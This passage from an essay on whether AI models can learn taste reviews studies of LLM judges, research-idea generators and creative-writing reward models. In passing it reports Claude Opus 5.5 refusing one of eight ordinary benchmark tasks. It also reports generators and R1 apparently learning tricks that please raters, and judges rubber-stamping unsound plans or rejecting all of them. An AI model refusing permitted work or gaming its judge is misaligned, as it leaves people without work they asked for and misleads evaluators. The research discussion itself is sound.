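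The researchers measure recovery by mutual information, the number of bits that one set of labels reveals about the other. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a perfect reconstruction recovers one bit per text and an unrelated one recovers none. Recovery was low. In one check, it averaged 0.052 bits across 55 concepts, which corresponds to agreement on about 63% of texts if the labels are balanced. Among prompts for the same concept, those with higher recovery generally produced more accurate labels, but recovery didn't reliably show which of two concepts the models labelled more accurately.

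To study the effect of capability, Spangher and colleagues compared 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion weights on 1,270 concepts. They also describe these curves as recovery, but in their appendix they define the plotted quantity differently, as the agreement between a model's labels and the consensus of the other models. They plotted this agreement against each model's score on 240 judgements that a program can check, and fitted either a straight line or an S-shaped curve. Their threshold for success was the agreement the three most capable models reached on simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

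| Agreement as models became more capable | Concepts | Kind that was unusually common | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelled off without falling clearly short of the threshold | 321 | Local patterns | A joke ends with a surprise |
| Was still rising | 884 | Patterns across the whole text | The coherence of a story's invented world |
| Levelled off below the threshold | 65 | Identity and social groups | Comic voice |

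The kinds are only tendencies. Just 23% of the 65 concepts in the last row concern identity or social groups. Of the 65, 41 came from humour and only two from creative writing, and those two are about 1% of the study's creative-writing concepts.

People often agree about the concepts on which the models levelled off. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of these 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of the 37 (76%). For example, annotators agreed about whom a dark-humour meme targets with a kappa of 0.72, though the figure for the originality of a joke's premise was only 0.19. Most of the high figures came from trained coders who worked from a fixed set of written definitions, so they are evidence that people can learn some of these concepts through instructions and practice, not that everybody shares them. Among the other concepts with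 published studies, people agreed poorly on 53%, including whether reporting is balanced. Models can therefore come to agree with one another about a concept even when people have reached no consensus on it.

### What the extrapolation assumes

The forecast for stronger models assumes that the curves will keep their shape. "Still rising" means only that a straight line fitted better than an S-shaped curve, and for 99% of these concepts the data couldn't show where a ceiling might lie. Agreement could level off just beyond the most capable model in the study. The forecast also assumes that the 240 checkable judgements measure the right kind of capability. The number of concepts that levelled off too low changed from 65 to 12 with one alternative way of placing the models on the scale, and to 273 with another. When the researchers divided the texts into two halves, only 15 of the 65 concepts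 levelled off too low in both.

Another assumption is that the models' consensus is a suitable standard. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models, stayed below the threshold on all 65 concepts. This doesn't confirm the limit, because GPT-5.6 also stayed below the threshold on 64 of 65 comparison concepts that had not levelled off too low. On the simple rules, it was more accurate than the three most capable of the 14 models but agreed less with the consensus. It may have scored lower on some concepts because it understood them better than the models that formed the consensus.

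Part of the limit also came from the texts. Spangher and colleagues tested the humour concepts on short Reddit jokes, which can't show a persona that a comedian keeps up across many works. When they used published humour pieces instead, average recovery for the 41 humour concepts that had levelled off rose from 0.022 to 0.064 bits with one model, while recovery for comparison concepts fell slightly. A concept such as parody may be quite easy to convey when the texts include examples of it.

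The researchers thought examples might convey what definitions couldn't. They added two "yes" texts and two "no" texts to the prompts, but recovery rose by only about 0.006 bits with two models and fell slightly with three smaller ones. However, the transmitter had labelled these examples itself, so any mistakes it made about comic voice would have carried over into them. The experiment doesn't show how much a model could learn from examples labelled by comedians or their audiences.

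### The limits of rubrics

Developers increasingly train and evaluate models with rubrics, lists of written criteria that an LLM judge applies. A rubric can convey a quality only if the judge already understands the words or can learn them from the rubric's explanation. A capable model can probably apply a criterion about a surprise ending correctly, but its scores for comic voice may be consistent and still measure the wrong quality. A second model won't necessarily expose the mistake, because it may misinterpret the criterion in the same way.

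Small changes in wording can change many of a model's judgements. Spangher and colleagues had a strong model judge the same texts once with only a concept's name and once with its definition as well, and 46% of the verdicts changed. Automatic tools for improving rubrics don't necessarily clarify the concept. One such tool mainly added scoring levels or format instructions in about three-quarters of its revisions, and it hardly ever explained what the concept meant.

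If Sibley was right about aesthetic terms, longer rubrics may not solve the problem, because no set of features such as sentence length and imagery will guarantee that a poem is delicate. A rubric can include the word "delicate", but the judge then needs the taste that the rubric was supposed to supply. Lists of criteria did little to help most of the judges on WritingPreferenceBench.

A developer can check each criterion separately by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of the people the work is for. If the verdicts differ, the developer can train a probe or a reward model on those people's choices instead. This requires enough labelled examples from people who agree with one another more than chance would predict.

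## Judging which research ideas are worth pursuing

Only readers can show whether a judgement about a story was right, but later outcomes can test a judgement about a research idea. Other scientists may build on the work or ignore it, and an experiment may succeed or fail. These outcomes measure different things. Predicting what a community will value is a separate ability from choosing an experiment that will work, and both differ from recognising a problem that deserves attention. A biologist may correctly predict that papers about a fashionable gene will attract citations, and know how to find out what the gene does, yet doubt that the answer is worth three years' work.

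### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to predict which of two papers would receive more citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024, matching papers from the same field and period where one had significantly more citations. The models were given only titles, abstracts and dates, and wrote out their reasoning before choosing a paper. Training made them more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that had led to correct answers.

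The researchers tested the models on 1,000 other pairs. They showed every pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and a model that always picked the first paper would score zero. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. The difference of 11 pairs is too small to show that the trained model is better, but training on the citation record brought a fairly small model to about the same accuracy as GPT-5.4.

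The trained model also scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after its training period. Those papers had little time to collect citations, so this tests early attention more than lasting influence. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, which suggests some of what it learned applies across fields. Like the judge trained on a Reddit forum's votes, these models learned to predict a community's judgments without taking part in it.

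In one example, the trained model had to choose between a paper on a new training algorithm and one on generating training data, published a week apart. It correctly picked the algorithm, on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful while methods of producing data change quickly. An experienced researcher might well say the same, but a model that learned to judge this way would favour any paper on a training algorithm, even if the algorithm was bad.

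### What citations leave out

The citation gap within each pair makes the task easier than most real decisions. Suppose a judge's estimates correlate at 0.6 with the papers' eventual standing, and both follow a bell curve. The judge would pick the better of two random papers about 70% of the time. It would be right about 86% of the time if the papers' standing differed by two standard deviations, a very large gap, but only about 60% of the time if the difference were half a standard deviation. A committee choosing among the last few proposals for a grant faces mostly small gaps.

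This may partly explain why an earlier project, *TastyBench*, found that leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would collect citations. *TastyBench* also suggested that citations might be a flawed measure of research taste.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) give reasons for that suspicion in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*: citations take years to accumulate, and they depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Tong and colleagues partly dealt with the second problem by testing their models on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic. Training still improved accuracy by at least eight percentage points, so the authors' reputations can't explain all of what the models learned.

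Citations can also lead to more citations, because researchers find papers through other papers' references. Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's joint verdict of qualified judges, but a citation count counts a careless author's reference as much as an expert's. They also acknowledge that some papers attract little notice at first and become influential much later. A network trained on early citations would learn to underrate such papers, as one trained on the Salon's decisions would have underrated Monet.

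### Using the judge to train a generator of ideas

Tong and colleagues next used a trained judge to teach another model to propose research. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several ideas for follow-up work. The judge compares each idea with all the others, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the generator wrote eight ideas, one that beat five of the other seven would earn 5/7. Training then makes the generator more likely to write ideas like those that earned high rewards. Because the judge has to choose between ideas, it can't give them all full marks, which is what Llama 3.3 did with the machine-written stories.

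Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared the ideas that the 30-billion-weight generator proposed before and after training. For 81.5% of 200 papers, a majority of the three rated the trained generator's idea as having more potential impact. The researchers relied mainly on these ratings, and nobody carried out the ideas.

A control experiment makes the gain harder to interpret. The researchers also trained the generator with a judge that had learned nothing from their citation pairs, and that generator's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. When the starting papers came from later months, the generator trained with the citation judge won 83.0% of the time and the control won 70.5%. Learning from citations helped, but well over half of the gain over a 50% win rate also appeared in the control. The generators may have learned partly to write the kind of proposal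 that language models rate highly, including the three used as evaluators.

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, also trained a generator on a language model's scores. Their system decides how adventurous to be at each step, for example whether to search its own field or a distant one. GPT-4.1 helped score each finished proposal for its distance from earlier work, its feasibility and its relevance. Training widened the range of research directions by 27.8% and raised predicted impact by up to 32 percentage points. The wider range is a change in what the system writes, but the impact gain is a prediction about work that nobody has done, and it has the same weakness as the verdicts on Tong and colleagues' ideas.

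### How little reviewers agree

Human reviewers are a less reliable standard than their role in science might suggest. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between peer reviewers had an average kappa of 0.17. If each reviewer accepts half of all papers, a kappa of 0.17 means that two reviewers make the same decision on about 58.5% of them, compared with 50% by chance. Gong and colleagues also cite evidence that neither seniority nor editorial experience makes reviewers more consistent.

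Many weak judgements can add up to a strong one, as in Condorcet's argument. If we treat 0.17 as the correlation between two reviewers' scores and assume that their errors are independent, the average scores of two panels of three will correlate at about 0.38, and those of two panels of 20 at about 0.80. Gong and colleagues argue that a field's publishing record works in this way, since it combines thousands of noisy decisions that journals have made over decades. However, averaging would not remove a prejudice shared by the whole field.

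To test whether models could learn from past publications, the researchers reduced published articles in eight social sciences to short pitches. Each pitch gave the research question and its theoretical framing, but not the methods, results or journal. Models had to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to, so guessing would score 25%. The highest score by a trained model ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

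In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same 120 pitches that the models did. Their majority vote, excluding ties, picked the right tier 41.6% of the time, while 11 leading models not trained for the task averaged 31.1%. Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on 4,479 other pitches, scored 59.2%. Training a model to give the tier directly worked better than training it to reason first, although Tong and colleagues' judges had learned by reasoning.

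This doesn't show that the small model understood management research better than the editors did. It had been trained on thousands of labelled examples and may have learned which topics and theories the leading journals favour. The editors had to guess the journals' decisions from pitches that left out the methods and results, which had also affected those decisions. And every pitch came from an article that some journal had accepted, so the test can't show whether the model would identify a good idea that every journal had rejected. But for predicting where an idea will be published, training on the publication record gave the model useful information that the editors' votes didn't provide.

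### Plans that cannot answer their question

An idea that a community would welcome is no use if the proposed experiment can't test it. The experiment may compare a new method with an unfairly weak one, or answers from the test may leak into the training data. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to detect such flaws before anyone ran the experiments.

The researchers took 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They used only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed, and labeled 641 plans sound and 458 unsound based on the reviewers' soundness scores. The models judged each plan twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with a strict instruction to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong.

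| Model and instruction | Unsound plans rejected | Sound plans accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 26% | 92% | 59% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 65% | 75% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 28% | 97% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72% | 66% | 69% |

Under the ordinary instruction, the models accepted 74% of the unsound plans. The strict instruction cut this to about 20%, but the models then rejected most of the sound plans as well. On average, they were no better at telling the two apart (last column) and had only become more likely to reject plans of either kind. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose judgement improved overall under the strict instruction. GPT-5.4 did best under the ordinary instruction and rejected every plan under the strict one.

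Some of the models' errors may come from the labels. The conference reviewers had read complete papers, and a paper can lose marks for a poorly run experiment even if its plan was sound. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. Under the ordinary instruction, the models still passed 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so these labels are uncertain too, but labelling errors are unlikely to account for such a strong tendency to approve.

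### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose useful experiments for a problem they are given. Its eight tasks come from AI development, such as selecting training data or predicting people's preferences. The model reads the problem and describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. Because the same agent does all the programming, a model gains little from being a good programmer.

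Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used in AI. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. The experts worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. Their best attempt on each task became the expert baseline, a harder standard than a typical expert's work.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. If the baseline takes 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reaches that score in 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score is lower than the baseline's, the comparison uses the model's score instead. A model that takes all 40 hours to reach a score the baseline reached in four has a multiplier of 4/40, or 0.1.

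Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed greatly between tasks, and the model refused one of the eight. An average run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

Improvements usually get harder to find, so a small lead in score can save a lot of time. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of her final score after 20 hours and needs 20 more for the rest. A model that scored about 5% higher than she did at every point would match her final score in half the time, so its multiplier would be 2. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean that the model's final results were 2.3 times as good. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' had doubled only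 about every 15 months.

The tasks also suit trial and error, because scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes and the score on one set of data is a good guide to the final score on another. When the researchers hid the scoring method and withheld these intermediate scores in a variation on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts didn't attempt this harder version. But a drop is what one would expect if the model had been relying partly on quick feedback in place of judgement.

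Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by repeating a run to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Although it could easily have done so, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could mistake noise for a pattern.

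Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. Compared with simply assuming that the next score will equal the last one, the best models made about half as much avoidable error, meaning error that doesn't come from random variation between runs. So models can predict to some extent which experiments will work, but trial and error is still necessary.

Every component of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified had already appeared in the published literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined known methods. The tasks evidently reward finding a good combination quickly. They don't test whether a model would recognise a new idea's worth or choose a worthwhile problem.

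### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' choice of problem and approach by comparing their proposals with papers published later. The models were given the literature of four areas of machine learning up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The papers used for comparison were published in the same areas between January and August 2026. One language model divided each proposal and paper into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another decided which parts matched, and rarer kinds of match counted for more.

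The proposals reached about 18% of the human level, which was itself low because researchers rarely duplicate one another. By the same measure, the 2026 papers in each area covered only about 11% to 14% of one another's content, so the proposals covered roughly 2%. The proposals also had fewer chances to match, since a typical set contained 300, while each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers. But this difference in size doesn't explain the whole gap, because when the researchers enlarged some sets by up to 17 times, matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

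The six models were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Several are small or inexpensive, and none is the flagship of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the study can't show how well the strongest models would do. The newer models in this group didn't match more ideas. The two trained before 2026 averaged about 26% of the human level, and the other four about 14%, even though their training data might have included some of the 2026 papers.

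A proposal that doesn't match a human paper may still be good, because a research community can pursue only some of the good ideas open to it, and its choices depend on fashion, funding and what its members already know. In one case, the human paper and a proposal both addressed the delay caused by moving experts, the many specialised parts of some language models, in and out of memory. The human researchers retrained the component that chooses experts so that it would reuse recent ones. The proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. This difference doesn't show which approach is better.

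Matching can't even rank the models by quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) looked for ideas that researchers were unlikely to propose. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to combinations of 273 recurring ideas. One network learned which ideas fit together in a paper, and another learned which combinations existing researchers were likely to produce. They then searched for sets of three ideas that fit together but that nobody was likely to combine. The resulting proposals were more varied than those from Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and experts rated them about as highly on average. Good ideas can therefore be ones that a research community is unlikely to propose, and a benchmark that rewarded only matching the community's choices would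 count them as failures.

In the same study, a field's routine work was much easier to predict than work that departed from it. Artiles and colleagues built their scores from papers published before 2025 and used them to select less than 1% of the possible combinations. The selection included combinations from 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly novel combinations, the best figure was 3.24 times.

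### What expert reviewers thought of the proposals

To find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities or weak ideas, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was only 4 points for presentation but 20 for expected success. Among documents with no match on the other side, the gap in expected success grew to 25 points, with papers at 72 and proposals at 47. The reviewers therefore judged the unmatched proposals to be weaker on average, not just different.

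The blinding was imperfect. The reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated, so they could have scored the proposals lower because they expected AI proposals to fail. The comparison also favours the papers because researchers can change an approach that isn't working, and may never publish a project that fails, whereas the proposals were untested plans. The averages also don't show the large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower for feasibility and expected success.

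A judgment that an idea will succeed is only a forecast. In an earlier study at Stanford, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human researchers propose machine-learning projects on seven topics, such as bias and safety. The digest *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes the model's proposals as competitive with the human researchers', but its evaluations of proposals as less convincing. Zhong and colleagues report that the initial advantage of model-generated ideas narrowed once people carried them out.

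Such a gap would be expected if raters reward qualities visible on the page, such as novelty, but miss practical obstacles that appear only during the work. This matters for any generator trained on ratings. Tong and colleagues trained their generator using a judge that had seen only titles and abstracts, so the training did little to discourage ideas that sounded important but would fail in the laboratory.

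### Asking researchers which proposal is better

A model could also learn what experienced researchers prefer before any outcome is known. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer questions about the field, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

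Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, and the other 18 models were too close to 50% to rule out guessing. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would typically be about 60%, so even Fable 5's result isn't strong evidence of taste. The result has some support from another test, in which Fable 5 scored 48% with brief reasoning and 60% with lengthy reasoning.

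The models scored low partly because they gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

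The way the benchmark was made also bears on premise 3, which holds that groups settle value by negotiation. Before discussion, a researcher's preference agreed with those of researchers outside the discussion only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% overall but 68% for preferences the researcher felt strongly confident about. Negotiation alone didn't lead to agreement with other experts, who mainly shared the judgements that researchers were confident in.

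A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had enough time. The commenter estimates that reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 had no web search. Researchers deciding how to spend a year would take much longer, and might agree more. The study therefore compares quick impressions, and it covers a young field with few settled results to judge by.

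### Which theorems matter

In mathematics, models now produce finished proofs as well as proposals. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that an internal version of its Astra model reached in 2026. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI estimates that the computing needed to find the solutions would have cost its customers about $2,000.

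OpenAI says all the problems are of substantial interest to the mathematicians who work on them. Lean can't confirm that, because it checks only whether a proof is correct. The ten results are good evidence that a model can answer questions mathematicians consider worthwhile, but not that it can find such questions itself. We also can't tell how well anyone chose the problems without knowing how many attempts failed.

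In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts. Choosing which of them to read is a considerable task. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao had already warned that proofs could go from scarce to overabundant, with results arriving faster than people can review them. Mathematicians would then have to decide which results matter, how to present them and what research should aim at. Willison (2026) quotes a description of Tao's "big mathematics", in which people do the creative parts of a task and AI does most of the technical work.

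Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, similarly told The Washington Post (2026) that mathematicians may spend more of their time setting research directions and "judging the depth and significance of ideas". These predictions about how people and machines will divide the work don't show that a model couldn't learn to judge ideas.

A direct test would be to have a model rank new theorems before specialists read them, then compare its ranking with the theorems mathematicians later used. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that a model could do fairly well when the differences are large, since their judge picked the more cited mathematics paper in 89.7% of pairs. Finer distinctions among unfamiliar results may be much harder, as they were with the newly written problems in Mishra and colleagues' experiment.

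## What the judge does to the creative work

Premise 4 holds that creative work needs a judge of value while it is being made. Judgement can affect a machine-written story at five points. Before anyone asks for a story, developers choose training data, as LAION did when it filtered pictures by a score for beauty. They also reward some outputs over others, as Tong and colleagues did to train their generator of research ideas. Once the writing starts, a person or a program can choose among drafts, revise the chosen one and decide when to stop. Premise 4 is about these last three, so a network that wrote well without them would be a counterexample.

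### The value of a good judge

If a model writes 16 drafts of a story and their quality follows a bell curve, the best draft will on average be 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. A perfect judge gains that much by picking it. An imperfect judge's favourite also leads by about 1.77 standard deviations in the judge's own scores, but some of that lead is error. If those scores correlate with quality at *r*, the expected gain in quality is *r* × 1.77 standard deviations.

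The formula that linked correlation to agreement between readers can also convert pairwise accuracy into correlation: *r* = sin(π × (pairwise accuracy − ½)). The LLM judges on WritingPreferenceBench averaged 53.9%, which implies an *r* of about 0.12. The probes in *JudgeBreak* averaged 78.1%, which implies 0.77.

In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six language models rate 1,103 ideas that people had proposed for solving business problems and saving water. The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the average rating given by three trained people.

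| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | *r* | Gain from 4 drafts | Gain from 16 | Gain from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| Like the probes | 78.1% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| Like the six models' average | 66.7% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| Like the average LLM judge | 53.9% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

A draft 1.36 standard deviations above average is better than about 91% of the model's drafts, while one 0.22 above average is better than only 59%. More drafts can't make up for a poor judge. Choosing between just two drafts with a judge whose *r* is 0.77 adds 0.44 standard deviations, more than choosing among 64 with a judge whose *r* is 0.12. Going from 16 drafts to 64 adds 0.45 standard deviations with the better judge but only 0.07 with the weaker one, so with the weaker judge the extra drafts are hardly worth generating.

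The calculation assumes that scores and quality are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and quality rises with the score at a constant rate. It also assumes that the accuracies apply to drafts by a single model, which they may not. In WritingPreferenceBench, the annotators' scores for the two texts in each pair differed clearly, which should make the pairs easier to judge than random ones, though errors in those scores would make any judge look less accurate. The probes were trained on labelled examples, and many of their tasks didn't involve fiction.

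Another assumption is that the judge has no systematic bias. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.5 with quality and at 0.6 with the density of imagery, and that density doesn't affect quality. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts will then, on average, be 0.88 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.06 above it in density. A reader of one such story gets a better story, but someone who reads a hundred will notice that they are all overloaded with imagery. If imagery starts to spoil a story beyond some point, picking the highest-scoring of enough drafts will select a story past that point. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

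### A judge trained on editors' corrections

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested draft selection with professional writers. They trained their judge on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that experts had edited to remove clichés, redundancy and other faults. Each paragraph came with quality scores from 1 to 10 before and after editing. A paragraph and its edited version make a clearer training example than two unrelated answers, because they differ mainly in what the editor thought worth changing.

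The judge was a small network, yet it averaged 74.3% accuracy across five collections of paired texts. GPT-4o averaged 40.9% without examples and 54.3% with five examples, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 51.7% and o3 averaged 64.3%. In a collection that paired human writing with machine writing, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time, so the text it rejected was usually the one they preferred.

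The 74.3% average overstates how well the trained judge assesses quality, because it includes a score of 99.8% on that same collection, where spotting the machine's text was enough. On the other four collections, the judge averaged about 68%. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text without assessing its quality, averaged 65.0% across all five. The trained judge scored 67.3% when people had written both texts, but 51.0% on votes by the public, so it had learned the preferences of professional writers rather than the public's.

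For the selection test, Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 first drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in fiction, non-fiction and marketing. A model trained on the experts' corrections produced 20 edited versions of each draft. The judge scored them, and the researchers dropped any that scored below the original. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a random edited version and the highest-scoring version, with three writers ranking each set. The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, the random version 2.09 and the first draft 2.26.

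Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among the edits. A randomly chosen edit gained 0.17 places over the first draft, and the judge's pick gained another 0.51. The judge's full contribution was larger, since the randomly chosen edit had already passed the judge's first round of selection.

The writers agreed with the judge on 66% of the pairs, and on 72.2% of those whose scores differed by more than a point. If 66% were the judge's accuracy on random drafts, *r* would be 0.48 and the gain from 20 drafts would be about 0.9 standard deviations. The true gain is probably smaller, because the pairs included the judge's favourites, which had unusually high scores. When two scores were within half a point, individual writers agreed with the judge only 55% of the time.

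That last figure limits what the judge can do during revision. In a separate test on passages with about eight expert corrections each, every correction raised the median score by 0.2. The total rise over a whole passage is large enough to be meaningful, but a writer who sees a 0.2 rise after one change learns very little about whether to keep the change or whether to stop revising.

### What over-rewarded fiction looks like

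A judge that reads quickly rewards whatever impresses at a glance. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the results in *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, an analysis of stories by DeepSeek's R1. The main fault is that R1 crammed its stories with flashy phrases that seize the reader's attention, which nostalgebraist calls "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg. Astral Codex Ten discusses the analysis along with examples from an experimental OpenAI model.

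Many of these phrases join something abstract to something physical. In one story, a jar of a boy's laughter breaks and the sound pools on the floor like amber. In another, a writer describes "emotions dyed and draped over sentences". Another critic, Coagulopath, noticed the same 20 or 30 stock images, such as echoes, whispers, rivers and heartbeats, and found that asking for a new story mostly produced the same material in a different order.

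Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks a model of limited ability learned a few simple tricks that work on untrained raters. He is guessing about how the companies trained the models, and the critics' catalogue is based on close reading, not a count. But his guess fits the reaction of Santiago Cortes, who relied on no theory of training when he wrote in ArtReview about the story that OpenAI's Sam Altman used to introduce the experimental model. Cortes said the most real thing about the story was "how desperate it is to be liked".

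Alexander also discusses an essay by a Kenyan writer whom people accuse of sounding like ChatGPT. The writer learned English composition for a school exam in which pupils had 40 minutes to impress a marker. They memorised lists of "wow words", opened with a proverb, and had characters stride purposefully instead of walk. If people write in the same style when a hurried judge decides their future, the judge may be more at fault than neural networks are.

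Alexander concedes that many of R1's phrases are fine individually and grate only because they come every few sentences. A record of choices between pairs of stories can't easily capture this. Each rater sees a trick once or twice and may reasonably like it, and the record doesn't show when a reader of fifty stories would tire of it.

Lambert's explanation in Interconnects is partly commercial. Companies train a model for helpfulness, clarity and honesty at once, so style competes with other goals, and he thinks no company would give up any mathematics or coding ability for slightly better prose. He says OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better, but that the company withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and uneconomic.

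### The "Artificial Hivemind"

If every company's judge rewards much the same things, different models should start to write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts are similar. Lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

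In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models in Alibaba's Qwen family gave identical answers, starting with "Empower Your Journey". When Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

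*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The original study's only baseline was the similarity between answers to different requests, about 0.11. But answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of such answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for the shared topic and format.

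They also re-examined the metaphors for time. They obtained the original answers from 43 of the models, and 90.2% of these used a river, while only 3.3% used weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and the rest were spread over dozens of other images. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Nobody knows whether people would do better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and many human writers might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot study, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers people submitted.

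Similarity also makes a judge less useful, because a judge can only choose among the drafts it gets. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, notes that success depends on the best idea, and so on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much they vary. If a model's drafts vary half as much in quality, a perfect judge gains half as much from 16 of them. An imperfect judge loses a larger share of its gain, because its errors stay the same size while the differences between drafts shrink. If its *r* was 0.5, it would fall to about 0.28, and its gain would fall from 0.88 to about 0.25 of the original standard deviation.

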